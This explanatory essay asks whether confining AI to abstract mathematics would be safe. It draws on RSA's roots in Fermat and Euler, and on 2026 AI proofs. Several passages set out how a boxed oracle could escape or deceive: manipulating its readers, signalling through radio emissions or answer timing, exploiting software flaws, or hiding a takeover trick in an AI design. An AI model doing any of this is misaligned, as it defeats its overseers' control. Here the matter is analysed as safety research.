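# Historical cases where purely theoretical results became strategically decisive, and what they say about confining AI to abstract problems

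## The question and the terms it needs

Some people who work on AI safety propose limiting the problems a powerful AI system works on. One version would allow only abstract problems, such as open questions in pure mathematics, and exclude questions about particular companies, weapons or people. Supporters hope such a system would do little harm even if it were far better than any human mathematician, because a theorem does not by itself move money or fire a missile. Whether they are right depends on how much an AI's answers to abstract problems can change the world.

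People have been solving abstract problems for more than two thousand years, so there is a record to consult. Most of the answers had no effect outside mathematics and physics, but a few contributed to codes, bombs and gunsights.

### Abstract problems, decisive results and lags

An abstract problem can be stated and answered in mathematical or theoretical terms, without reference to a particular machine, place or person. "Is there a largest prime number?" is an abstract problem, and Euclid showed that the answer is no. "Which two primes did this bank multiply to make its key?" is not abstract, because it refers to a particular bank. Removing that reference turns it into a request to factor one very large number, which looks like any other exercise. Confinement to abstract problems means allowing an AI system to receive and answer only abstract problems. Such a rule sorts problems by their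 wording, regardless of how somebody later uses the answers.

A result is strategically decisive if it changes what states can do to one another, and the change would not have happened then without it. Suppose a mathematician finds a method that breaks the cipher protecting a navy's orders in an afternoon. If an enemy learns the method and can read orders it could not read before, the result is decisive. If the enemy already had a clerk in the signals office copying out every order, the result is not decisive, however difficult or famous it is.

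The lag of a result is the time from its publication or discovery to its first strategic use. In 1640 Pierre de Fermat stated a theorem about the remainders left when powers are divided by a prime. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman built an encryption scheme on Leonhard Euler's extension of that theorem, published in 1763. If their scheme counts as the first strategic use, the lag is 337 years from Fermat's statement or 214 from Euler's publication. The lag therefore depends on which end points are chosen, and two historians can give very different figures for the same theorem and both be right.

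### Three tests for a historical case

A story about a theorem that won a war is easy to tell and hard to check. Three questions help:

- Was the result theoretical when its author found it?
- Would the strategic change have come then without it?
- What else did the change need?

Whether a result was purely theoretical matters because an AI confined to abstract problems could produce only theory. A discovery that came from laboratory experiments or from building a device is weak evidence about what a system restricted to mathematics could supply.

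The hardest question to settle is whether the change would have come anyway, since nobody can rerun the 1940s without a particular paper. The best evidence is often independent rediscovery, in which people find the same result without knowing of the first discovery. If two groups reached a result a year apart, removing the earlier group would probably have delayed it by about a year. A year can still matter a great deal in wartime, which is why the definition of "decisive" includes the word "then".

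The other ingredients might include factories, raw materials, trained engineers, stolen documents or a fast computer. They affect safety because governments have many chances to notice and stop the work if a theory can't hurt anyone without a large industrial plant, but few if one person with a laptop is enough.

### Number theory, nuclear physics and control theory

Number theory is the study of whole numbers, especially primes, which are whole numbers greater than one that are divisible only by one and themselves. Much of public-key cryptography is based on number theory. In public-key cryptography, the owner of a pair of keys publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its security depends on the difficulty of problems such as recovering two large primes from their product.

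Nuclear physics is the study of the nucleus, the small dense core of the atom, and the forces that hold it together. It is relevant to war because of fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and neutrons that can split other nuclei.

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by measuring what it does and correcting it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Soldiers need it for aiming, because a gun firing at a moving aircraft has to point where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives.

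### Proofs and the programs that check them

A proof shows that a mathematical statement must be true through steps that each follow from definitions, assumptions or earlier results. For example, any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number, so the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Checking examples could not prove this, because there are infinitely many pairs of odd numbers.

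Research proofs are much longer, and they leave out steps that the author expects an expert to fill in. Mathematicians have traditionally decided by consensus whether to believe them, and referees read a paper before a journal prints it, which can take years if the paper is long and technical (Melissa Lee, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, Information Age, 2026).

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps to check by hand, so a program called a proof checker does it. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. An author writes the statement and the proof in Lean's language, and Lean rejects the proof if any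 step doesn't follow. New proofs can cite Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

Until recently, the obstacle to formal proof was the labor it took. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can have their own papers checked.

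A checker's most important limit is that it cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the author meant to prove. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right and that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but only a human reader would notice that it was the wrong statement. Someone also has to confirm that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem and not a similar one, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean, which has had at least one bug that could be exploited this way.

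A Lean proof is also a computer program. Buzzard opened Anthropic's 13 million lines inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, because code from an AI could in theory delete the user's files. So even an answer containing only a theorem and its proof can act on a computer if people check it carelessly.

A proof checker is appealing for confinement because it lets people accept an answer without trusting the system that produced it. But the check shows only that the theorem is true. Lean checks a proof that a cipher is weak the same way it checks a proof about stacking spheres, so a successful check doesn't show whether the result has strategic uses.

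### AI in mathematics at the end of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten problems, each with no progress on its central question for at least a decade. Each result cost less than $2,000 in computing at list prices, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without getting a result.

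A much larger release that autumn did include the number of problems attempted. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, all produced by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it produced manuscripts on roughly one in eleven. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, a subscription product.

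The quality of the papers was uneven. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but Buzzard found around 38 cases in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to a favorite problem and found it unintelligible. The release was still significant. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry that a rush to formalize everything could do lasting damage, but they also call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems".

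The Riemann hypothesis came six weeks later. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. It concerns how regularly the primes are spread. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), closely approximates it. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the two never exceeds (√x · ln x) / (8π) once x passes 2,657. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and li(x) differs from this count by 38,263, well within the bound of 1.1 million. Computers had confirmed such figures for decades, but only a proof could establish the bound for every x.

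On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had passed it using an inert copy that could not run anything hidden in the source.

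Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet fully explain why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. Rubinstein is also drafting an account for human readers. The draft is 265 pages long and still relies on the Lean code for thirteen steps of the argument.

Human help also differed between the two events. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, while the October event used single prompts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) draws this contrast from Quanta Magazine's report. An AI that only receives problems and returns answers would be closer to the October case.

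The Riemann hypothesis is also a useful case for trying out the three tests. It was certainly theoretical, but it is hard to name anything a state can do with the theorem that it could not do a month earlier, partly because people who needed the hypothesis had long been free to assume it. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a fast method of recognizing primes is always correct if a generalized form of the hypothesis holds. Anyone could use the method from then on without waiting for a proof. Without a strategic change to explain, the other two questions do not apply.

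Some people still find the event alarming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, argues that the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything with a definite test of success, including the improvement of AI itself. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this argument in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, along with the remark that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky's concern is what the system could do next on other problems, which leaves open what a theorem itself can do once it is known.

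Confining AI to abstract problems was a thought experiment until machines could do research mathematics. Now one prompt and a few hours of computing can settle a question that specialists had failed to answer for decades, and OpenAI says it is working to release the model that produced the October results. Research of this kind already extends to cryptography. Willison noted that, days before the summer's ten results, Anthropic reported cryptographic weaknesses it had found with Claude.

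## Three views of confining AI to abstract problems

People disagree about what confining an AI to abstract problems would achieve. Some consider it a real safeguard. Others think it is no barrier, because readers will put the results to practical use. A middle view is that it delays that use, for a long time in some fields and only briefly in others.

The proposal is a version of an older idea, the oracle, which is an AI system that only answers questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, explain that oracles attracted safety researchers because they can affect the world only through the people who consult them. An oracle might therefore be usable before anyone knows how to give an AI goals that suit human beings. But Sarma and Hay also quote a warning from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that an advanced oracle could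 guess each user's weaknesses, find the arguments that would work on that user and persuade them to give it power.

Researchers have suggested countermeasures such as sealing the machine off physically, running it in a simulated world, allowing it only yes-or-no answers, or resetting it after every question so that it cannot gradually persuade its operators. Confining it to abstract problems also limits what the questions may be about.

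### Confinement as a safeguard

The most practical argument for confinement is that a machine can check the answers. Sarma and Hay treat computer algebra systems, which students use to solve equations and integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics. These systems make mistakes that a proof checker would catch. Given (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0, a system may cancel first and return x = 1, although the left side is 0/0 there and so is undefined. For the integral of xⁿ, it may return xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which fails when n = −1, where the right answer is ln x. Sarma and Hay suggest joining such systems to theorem provers and point out that verifying a proof often takes far less computing than finding one.

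Finding a proof can take far more computation than checking one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁷⁰) strings of 100 symbols, and a prover has to find one that is a valid proof. A checker reads only the string it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, mention a 300-line checker whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. They add that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood.

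Even so, Sarma and Hay do not call mathematical oracles safe. They think flaws in such an oracle are not inherently risky if people use it only for mathematics, but a larger AI system that includes the oracle might exploit them, for example by giving users answers too difficult to verify. Their paper therefore gives more support to a standalone mathematical oracle than to one built into a general assistant.

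Another argument for confinement, which concerns what the system knows, comes from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, who make the case in *Thoughts on Human Models* for developing AI systems that do not model people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the officials who review the plans find them convincing. If the AI knows a lot about what convinces officials, the plans may only look good. If it knows about transport and nothing about the reviewers, a convincing plan is more likely to be a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high score means more from a student who studied the subject than from one who studied only past papers.

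A system that knows nothing about people would find it harder to exploit their habits of reading, which matters for mathematics because people still have to judge what a formal statement means. It would also be worse at hiding its activities or guessing which loopholes its overseers might miss. Ignorance of people could also limit the damage from programming errors. An error that reversed the sign of a system's goal, so that it minimized what it should maximize, would be less frightening if the goal were solving puzzles than if it were satisfying human preferences.

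Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their arguments decisive. They note that a set of puzzles carries some information about the people who wrote it, so it is hard to keep an AI completely ignorant of people. They also ask how anyone would use a superb theorem prover to improve the future.

A participant in an online debate about AI that thinks only about mathematics went further, arguing that such an agent will not take over the real world. In this view, it need not even know that the world exists, since nobody can deduce that from first principles. Its developers could train it without human data, much as DeepMind's program MuZero learned games by playing them. The participant doubted that such a system would derive the physical world from the Peano axioms, a short list of rules for the whole numbers.

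An opponent objected that people cannot keep computers secure even against other people, and that an AI might escape through a flaw in its software and reach a developer's machine when the developer logs in to fix something. A second participant, who agreed with the first, made the more modest claim that a narrow mathematical assistant could relatively safely reach a higher level of skill than a general AI that knew about computers and humans, but did not believe that such an assistant would make it possible to save the world.

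This argument fits current systems badly. Claude, which found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, learned from a vast amount of human writing and can also draft a letter or write a program. Restricting it to mathematics would change what people ask it, but would not remove what it has learned about them. To get the protection that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, developers would have to build a different kind of system, and it is an open question whether narrow training keeps a system's abilities narrow.

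Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a system of this kind in 2020 and called it STEM AI, after the abbreviation for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in those fields and use transparency tools, which inspect its internal workings, to confirm that it was not modeling anything else. Hubinger's main reason, also given in *Thoughts on Human Models*, was that a system without a detailed picture of human behavior would be less able to trick people. His proposal also covered work outside mathematics, such as protein folding and nanotechnology.

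Hubinger also listed serious problems with STEM AI. The most capable systems of this type would probably still develop aims that conflicted with human interests unless other methods prevented it. A model limited to problems in its permitted field could still create another model without that limit. And a system without knowledge of people cannot help make AI serve them. STEM AI might therefore advance technology, including the means of building more AI, without making that AI any safer.

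Of the early accounts of confinement, Hubinger's comes closest to a full proposal, and it depends on the results being powerful. Hubinger thought that purely technical work could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and possibly a decisive strategic advantage. The owners could then afford to invest in aligning other systems. But an advantage that large contradicts the hope that abstract work would leave the world largely unchanged.

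*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out a more recent, related proposal, Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI". It would form theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities. Its output would have to be the best available estimate, so it could not choose an answer for its effects. The proposal restricts the form of the answers but not their subject, so a Scientist AI could estimate the chance that a bank will fail, which confinement to abstract problems would forbid.

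The remaining argument for confinement is that theory has no practical effect until human institutions act on it. Kucharski writes in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence* that proving something has never been enough, because people still have to choose what to do with the knowledge. Someone must read the theorem, see a use for it, find money and persuade others to help. Those steps give governments chances to intervene, but only in fields where applying a theory takes that much help.

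### The provability-oracle dialogue

The opposing view is that a confined AI can be harmless or useful but not both. Eliezer Yudkowsky presented this view in a dialogue about a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle", which would report whether a given statement can be proved from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory. Mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics from these axioms. In the dialogue, Alice proposes one restriction after another, and Bob looks for a way around each.

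Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on giving it a stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to define precisely. Bob also thinks the point of building such an AI is to protect the world from other, more dangerous ones, and he doubts that answers alone could do that. The operators could ask how to build a machine that acts in the world, but then they might as well have built that machine directly. He argues that a design that is 0.01% safer would not justify a large loss of usefulness.

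Alice then puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link. Bob points out that the electric currents in its circuits also give off radio waves, and that people cannot list every strategy open to something much smarter than they are. Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware. Bob says the AI can still manipulate the person who reads its answers. Alice proposes not telling it about humans, but Bob suspects it could deduce a lot about them from its code.

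Next, Alice limits the answers to a few bits. Bob notices that the timing of an answer also carries information, since an AI that can choose among 1,024 moments to reply can convey ten bits through that choice alone. Alice therefore makes the AI reply at a fixed time. She would use the few remaining bits to learn which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger from AI. Bob does not trust the answer, because an AI with the wrong goals might pick the policy that leads to a hostile AI in the future, and might manage to coordinate with that AI without ever having had contact with it.

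In Alice's last and strictest design, people choose the theorems in advance. The AI sends its proofs to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the AI. Bob agrees that this system might work.

Confining AI to abstract problems might work because it leaves the AI almost nothing to decide. A sound verifier outputs 1 only for a valid proof, so the AI cannot make a false statement look true. It can only supply a proof or fail to supply one. Nobody reads the proof, so a message hidden in it would reach no one.

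But Bob now considers the machine useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that the machine could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob responds with the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, which studied the mathematics of AI. He says some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead if the machine had existed all along, but MIRI's would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want and most of their work is thinking up the theorems.

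So Alice asks whether the machine could suggest theorems as well. It might, for example, outline a "tiling agent", an AI design that could build successors with the same goals as its own. The danger then returns, because a machine that chooses what to prove can send many possible messages, and it would be sending them to people who design AI. Bob fears that the machine would hide a trick in the design that let it take control later.

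The dialogue is strongest as a warning about how people would use such a machine. None of the prominent mathematical results of 2026 came from anything like Alice's last box. OpenAI posted hundreds of manuscripts for anyone to read, and mathematicians are searching Claude's 17 million lines for the ideas behind the proof. They want to understand why a theorem is true, which they cannot learn from a single bit, and each step toward understanding it reopens a channel that Alice had closed.

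Bob calls a result "useless" if it would not rescue the world from dangerous AI. That is a very high standard, and a result could fall far short of it and still let one navy read another's orders. Even if Bob is right that an AI in the strictest box could not save anyone, its results might still do harm.

### Would proofs of preset theorems change little?

Recent events allow a partial test of Bob's claim. As he predicted, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has given no state a new ability that anyone can name. Then, on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, Leslie Valiant's VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the conjecture as an algebraic cousin of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

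Valiant's conjecture is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the formula for the permanent is likewise the formula for the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant of an n-by-n table grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n.

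Anthropic proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c(ln n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Either bound rules out a fast method, because it eventually exceeds any fixed power nᵏ, which equals exp(k ln n). The best known method needs about 2ⁿ steps, so there is still a wide gap between the bounds and what is achievable today. For strategy, the important point is that proving no fast method exists does not immediately let anyone do anything new.

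Mathematicians' accounts of their work also support Bob on the value of choosing theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem that was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it simple to express. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) judged AI strong at searching and recombining existing ideas and weak at building new theory. The autumn's results came after that judgment, and the essay predicted that AI would probably close the gap soon. If it does, a machine that chooses its own theorems will be more valuable, and the restriction that made Alice's box safe will be harder to keep.

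Some preset theorems, however, would be very valuable to the person asking. For example, someone could factor 91 by asking whether it has a divisor from 2 to 5. It doesn't, but it has one from 6 to 7, and since 6 fails, the divisor is 7. Each question is a precise mathematical statement with a yes-or-no answer, and each answer roughly halves the remaining range. A composite number of 600 digits has a divisor of at most 300 digits, so about 1,000 answers would find one. If the number came from somebody's encryption key, the answers would reveal the secret. Alice's box would prevent this because it answers once and thermite destroys the verifier, but a reusable box would allow it.

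The example assumes an AI that can answer such questions for very large numbers. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that no one has publicly shown that AI can break widely used modern encryption. Even so, a narrow channel does not make a theorem harmless, because the asker may already know how to use a "yes" answer.

A proof that P equals NP would be a more dramatic case, and the answer "yes" alone might set off a worldwide search for fast methods. Yet the theorem could be useless in practice. A method counts as fast in this theory even if its running time grows as n¹⁰⁰, which would mean 10¹⁰⁰ steps for a problem of size 10. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told Basu and Sabin that if P equals NP, nearly all cryptography would be breakable in theory but not necessarily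 in practice. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, and a proof of that would not help codebreakers.

Software is the best counterexample, and a mostly hopeful one, to Bob's claim that researchers seldom know in advance which theorem they want. Software engineers often know that they want to prove a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify, for example, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. In their plan, people keep control of the specification, while AI writes the program and a proof that the program satisfies it. A simple checker then accepts or rejects the result. Eventually, computers would refuse to run any program without such a proof.

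People have done this by hand for a few programs, including a small operating system called seL4, but it took an enormous amount of labor. AI is reducing the labor required. Tegmark reports in *Provably Safe AI* that AI produced verified code for 82% of tasks in Dafny (a language designed for such proofs), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. If these rates keep rising, proving preset theorems could make many systems much harder to break into, which would be a strategic change.

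The counterexample has limits. A program has to leave the box before anyone can run it, so Bob's worry about rich channels applies here too, although the proof rules out whatever the specification forbids. Specifications also have to describe the world. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that any proof of safety depends on a model of the world in which the device will operate. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining proofs with scientific world-models. An AI that helps build those models is no longer working only on abstract problems.

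So Bob's claim holds for the famous open questions and for research that consists mostly of finding the right question. It fails when someone already has a use for the answer. A safety rule that requires the theorems to be chosen in advance therefore protects people only if the person choosing them has no harmful use in mind, or if someone else can recognize such a use from the wording.

### Abstraction as a delay

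Few sources fully state the view that confining AI to abstract problems gains time. The parts of this view come from work on dangerous knowledge and on the order in which technologies arrive.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds, including data hazards, which are specific enough to use, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a fact that was already available.

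An abstract result usually starts as an idea hazard. People have to add details before they can use it, and how long that takes depends on what is missing. A physical theory may need materials and machinery that do not exist yet. A method for breaking a cipher may need only a programmer, which makes it almost a data hazard from the start. For example, Birch (2026) recounts in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that in July 2026 Claude found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme whose designers soon withdrew it from NIST's evaluation.

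Whether a delay helps depends on how long the defense takes. Suppose an enemy needs ten years to turn a published theorem into a working attack, and defenders need six years to replace everything the attack would break. The defenders can start as late as four years after publication and still finish in time. If the enemy needs a month, the defenders must start years before the theorem is published.

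Bostrom's idea of differential technological development applies this reasoning to whole technologies. Under it, governments and funders would try to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. *Differential technology development*, a paper by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and three colleagues, compares this to the preferential support given to low-emission technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues think the approach may be particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI.

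The idea has a much older precedent. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also helped cities under attack and spread the defensive half of military theory first, hoping to make aggression impractical.

From this point of view, a confined AI could be valuable if people gave it the right problems in the right order. For example, it would prove that important software is secure before it found new methods of attack. Hubinger worries that STEM AI would produce powerful technology before the means of controlling it.

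Cryptography is a current example. Governments and businesses are replacing encryption that a future quantum computer could break, and Basu and Sabin report that a sudden mathematical advance could drastically shorten the time they have. Many organizations do not know which algorithms they use, and some upgrades require new equipment. On December 2, 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up the replacement of their encryption.

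People who hold this view would hope that warnings work that way, with the theory arriving before the danger is practical and defenders using the interval. They cannot count on having that interval every time. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) expected AI companies to release a major theoretical advance in codebreaking that would not endanger any deployed system soon, but also took seriously the rumors of more dangerous results and thought it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed.

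A deeper difficulty with relying on delays is that the historical lags come from a time when humans did all the work of turning theory into practice. A confined AI's theorem can now go straight to an unconfined AI that writes software and designs experiments, without waiting for people to learn the subject. AI may remove most of the delay where the slow part was thinking, but much of it may remain where the slow part was building a factory.

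### Where the views part

Each view depends on claims about how theory has become useful, and people can check many of these claims against history. Seven questions separate the views:

- Does useless work stay useless? Supporters of confinement need most of it to remain so for as long as the rule matters. G. H. Hardy said much the same about his own subject, number theory, in 1940, and public-key cryptography later made use of it.
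- Does theory act alone? The argument about institutions fails in any field where a dangerous result needs only a computer.
- Does theory lead or follow demand? Military planners may have asked for the important results, in which case someone could watch for suspicious requests. A result that existed for years before anyone saw its use would pass through such a filter.
- How long is the lag? The case for abstraction as a delay depends on a lag long enough for defenders to act. It also matters whether lags have become shorter, and what filled them.
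- What could people foresee? A rule that admits harmless problems and rejects dangerous ones requires somebody to tell them apart beforehand. If the best experts of the past could not do this, a committee reviewing an AI's problems may not manage it either.
- Can people withhold results? Operators could let an AI work freely on abstract problems and keep the dangerous answers secret. That buys little if independent rediscovery usually follows within a year or two.
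- Can an AI be held to a subject? The argument from ignorance of people requires a system that is excellent at mathematics and poor at nearly everything else. Developers would have to be able to build one, and they would need a reason to prefer it to a general system that does mathematics just as well.

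## Number theory and cryptography: does useless mathematics stay useless?

Number theory, which Hardy thought useless, is the usual example of pure mathematics that turned out to be useful. People studied it for centuries because they enjoyed the problems, yet an encryption scheme built on two of its oldest theorems is still widely used.

### The theorems of Fermat and Euler

Fermat stated his theorem on October 18, 1640, in a letter to the mathematician Bernard Frénicle de Bessy. If p is a prime and a is any whole number, then p divides aᵖ − a. For example, 2⁷ − 2 = 126, which is 7 × 18. When p does not divide a, p also divides aᵖ⁻¹ − 1, as in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 = 7 × 9.

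Mathematicians usually write the second form as aᵖ⁻¹ ≡ 1 (mod p), which means both sides leave the same remainder when divided by p. On a clock, five hours after nine is two because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

Fermat gave no proof. Euler published one in 1736, and in 1763 he extended the theorem to divisors that are not prime. His version uses φ(n), the number of whole numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n except 1. For n = 10 these are 1, 3, 7 and 9, so φ(10) = 4. Euler's theorem is that if a and n share no factor except 1, then a^φ(n) ≡ 1 (mod n).

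The theorem makes very large powers easy to handle. For example, dividing 222 by φ(10) = 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so 7²²² has the same last digit as 7² = 49, namely 9.

When n is the product of two different primes p and q, φ(n) equals (p − 1)(q − 1). For 33 = 3 × 11, that is 2 × 10 = 20. Modern encryption uses the fact that this formula is quick for anyone who knows the two primes but no help to anyone who knows only their product.

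### The problem of sharing keys

In traditional encryption, the sender and the recipient use the same secret key, so they must first exchange it by some secure means, such as a trusted courier. This works for an embassy but not for a large network. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) pointed out that n users form (n² − n)/2 pairs, each of which needs its own key. For 1,000 users that is 499,500 keys, and for a million users it is almost 500 billion. Waiting for a courier would also be impractical for two companies that had never dealt with each other and wanted to start talking.

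Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed splitting the key into a public one and a secret one. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the idea to a padlock. Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office. Alice puts her message in a box and locks it with one of them, and only Bob has the key. The mathematical equivalent is a calculation that anyone can do but nobody can reverse without a secret known to its designer. Diffie and Hellman called this a trap-door one-way function. They showed that it would also provide signatures, since the owner could apply the secret key to a message and anyone could check the result with the public key.

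They did not have a practical example of such a function. What they did have was a way for two people to agree on a key in public. Suppose everybody knows the prime 11 and the base 2:

1. Alice picks a secret number, 3, and announces 2³ = 8.
2. Bob picks a secret number, 4, and announces 5, the remainder when 2⁴ = 16 is divided by 11.
3. Alice raises Bob's 5 to the power 3. The result is 125, which leaves a remainder of 4.
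4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 4. The result is 4,096, which also leaves a remainder of 4.

Both now hold the number 4, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who wants it must find which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 8, a task known as the discrete logarithm problem. This is trivial for the prime 11, but for a prime of 200 binary digits, Diffie and Hellman estimated that each user would need at most 400 multiplications for each calculation and the eavesdropper about 10³⁰ operations. They could not prove that no faster method existed.

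### How RSA works

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out to find the missing function. In *The Early Days of RSA*, Rivest recalls that they discarded many attempts and at times thought the task impossible. They kept returning to number theory because a solution seemed to need algebraic structure. The scheme they found in 1977, RSA, is named after their initials.

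With very small primes, a user sets up RSA as follows:

1. Choose two primes, p = 3 and q = 11, and multiply them to get n = 33.
2. Calculate φ(33) = 2 × 10 = 20.
3. Choose e = 3 and d = 7, whose product, 21, is one more than 20.
4. Publish n and e, and keep p, q and d secret.

To send the message 4, Alice calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. Bob raises 31 to the power 7 and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33. He doesn't need to work out the full number, 27,512,614,111. Since only the remainder matters and 31 is 2 less than 33, he can replace 31 with −2. (−2)⁷ = −128, and adding 33 four times gives 4, the original message.

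The scheme works because of Euler's theorem. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 3 × 7 = 21. The theorem gives 4²⁰ ≡ 1 (mod 33), so 4²¹ leaves the same remainder as 4. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* also proves that the scheme works for messages that share a factor with n, such as 3 or 11. Euler's theorem does not apply to these messages, so the proof uses Fermat's theorem for each prime separately.

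An enemy knows n = 33 and e = 3 and wants d. The obvious way to find it is to factor 33, calculate φ(33) and work out d as Bob did. Factoring 33 is easy, but Rivest and colleagues estimated that factoring a 200-digit number would take 3.8 billion years with the fastest method they knew, at a million operations a second.

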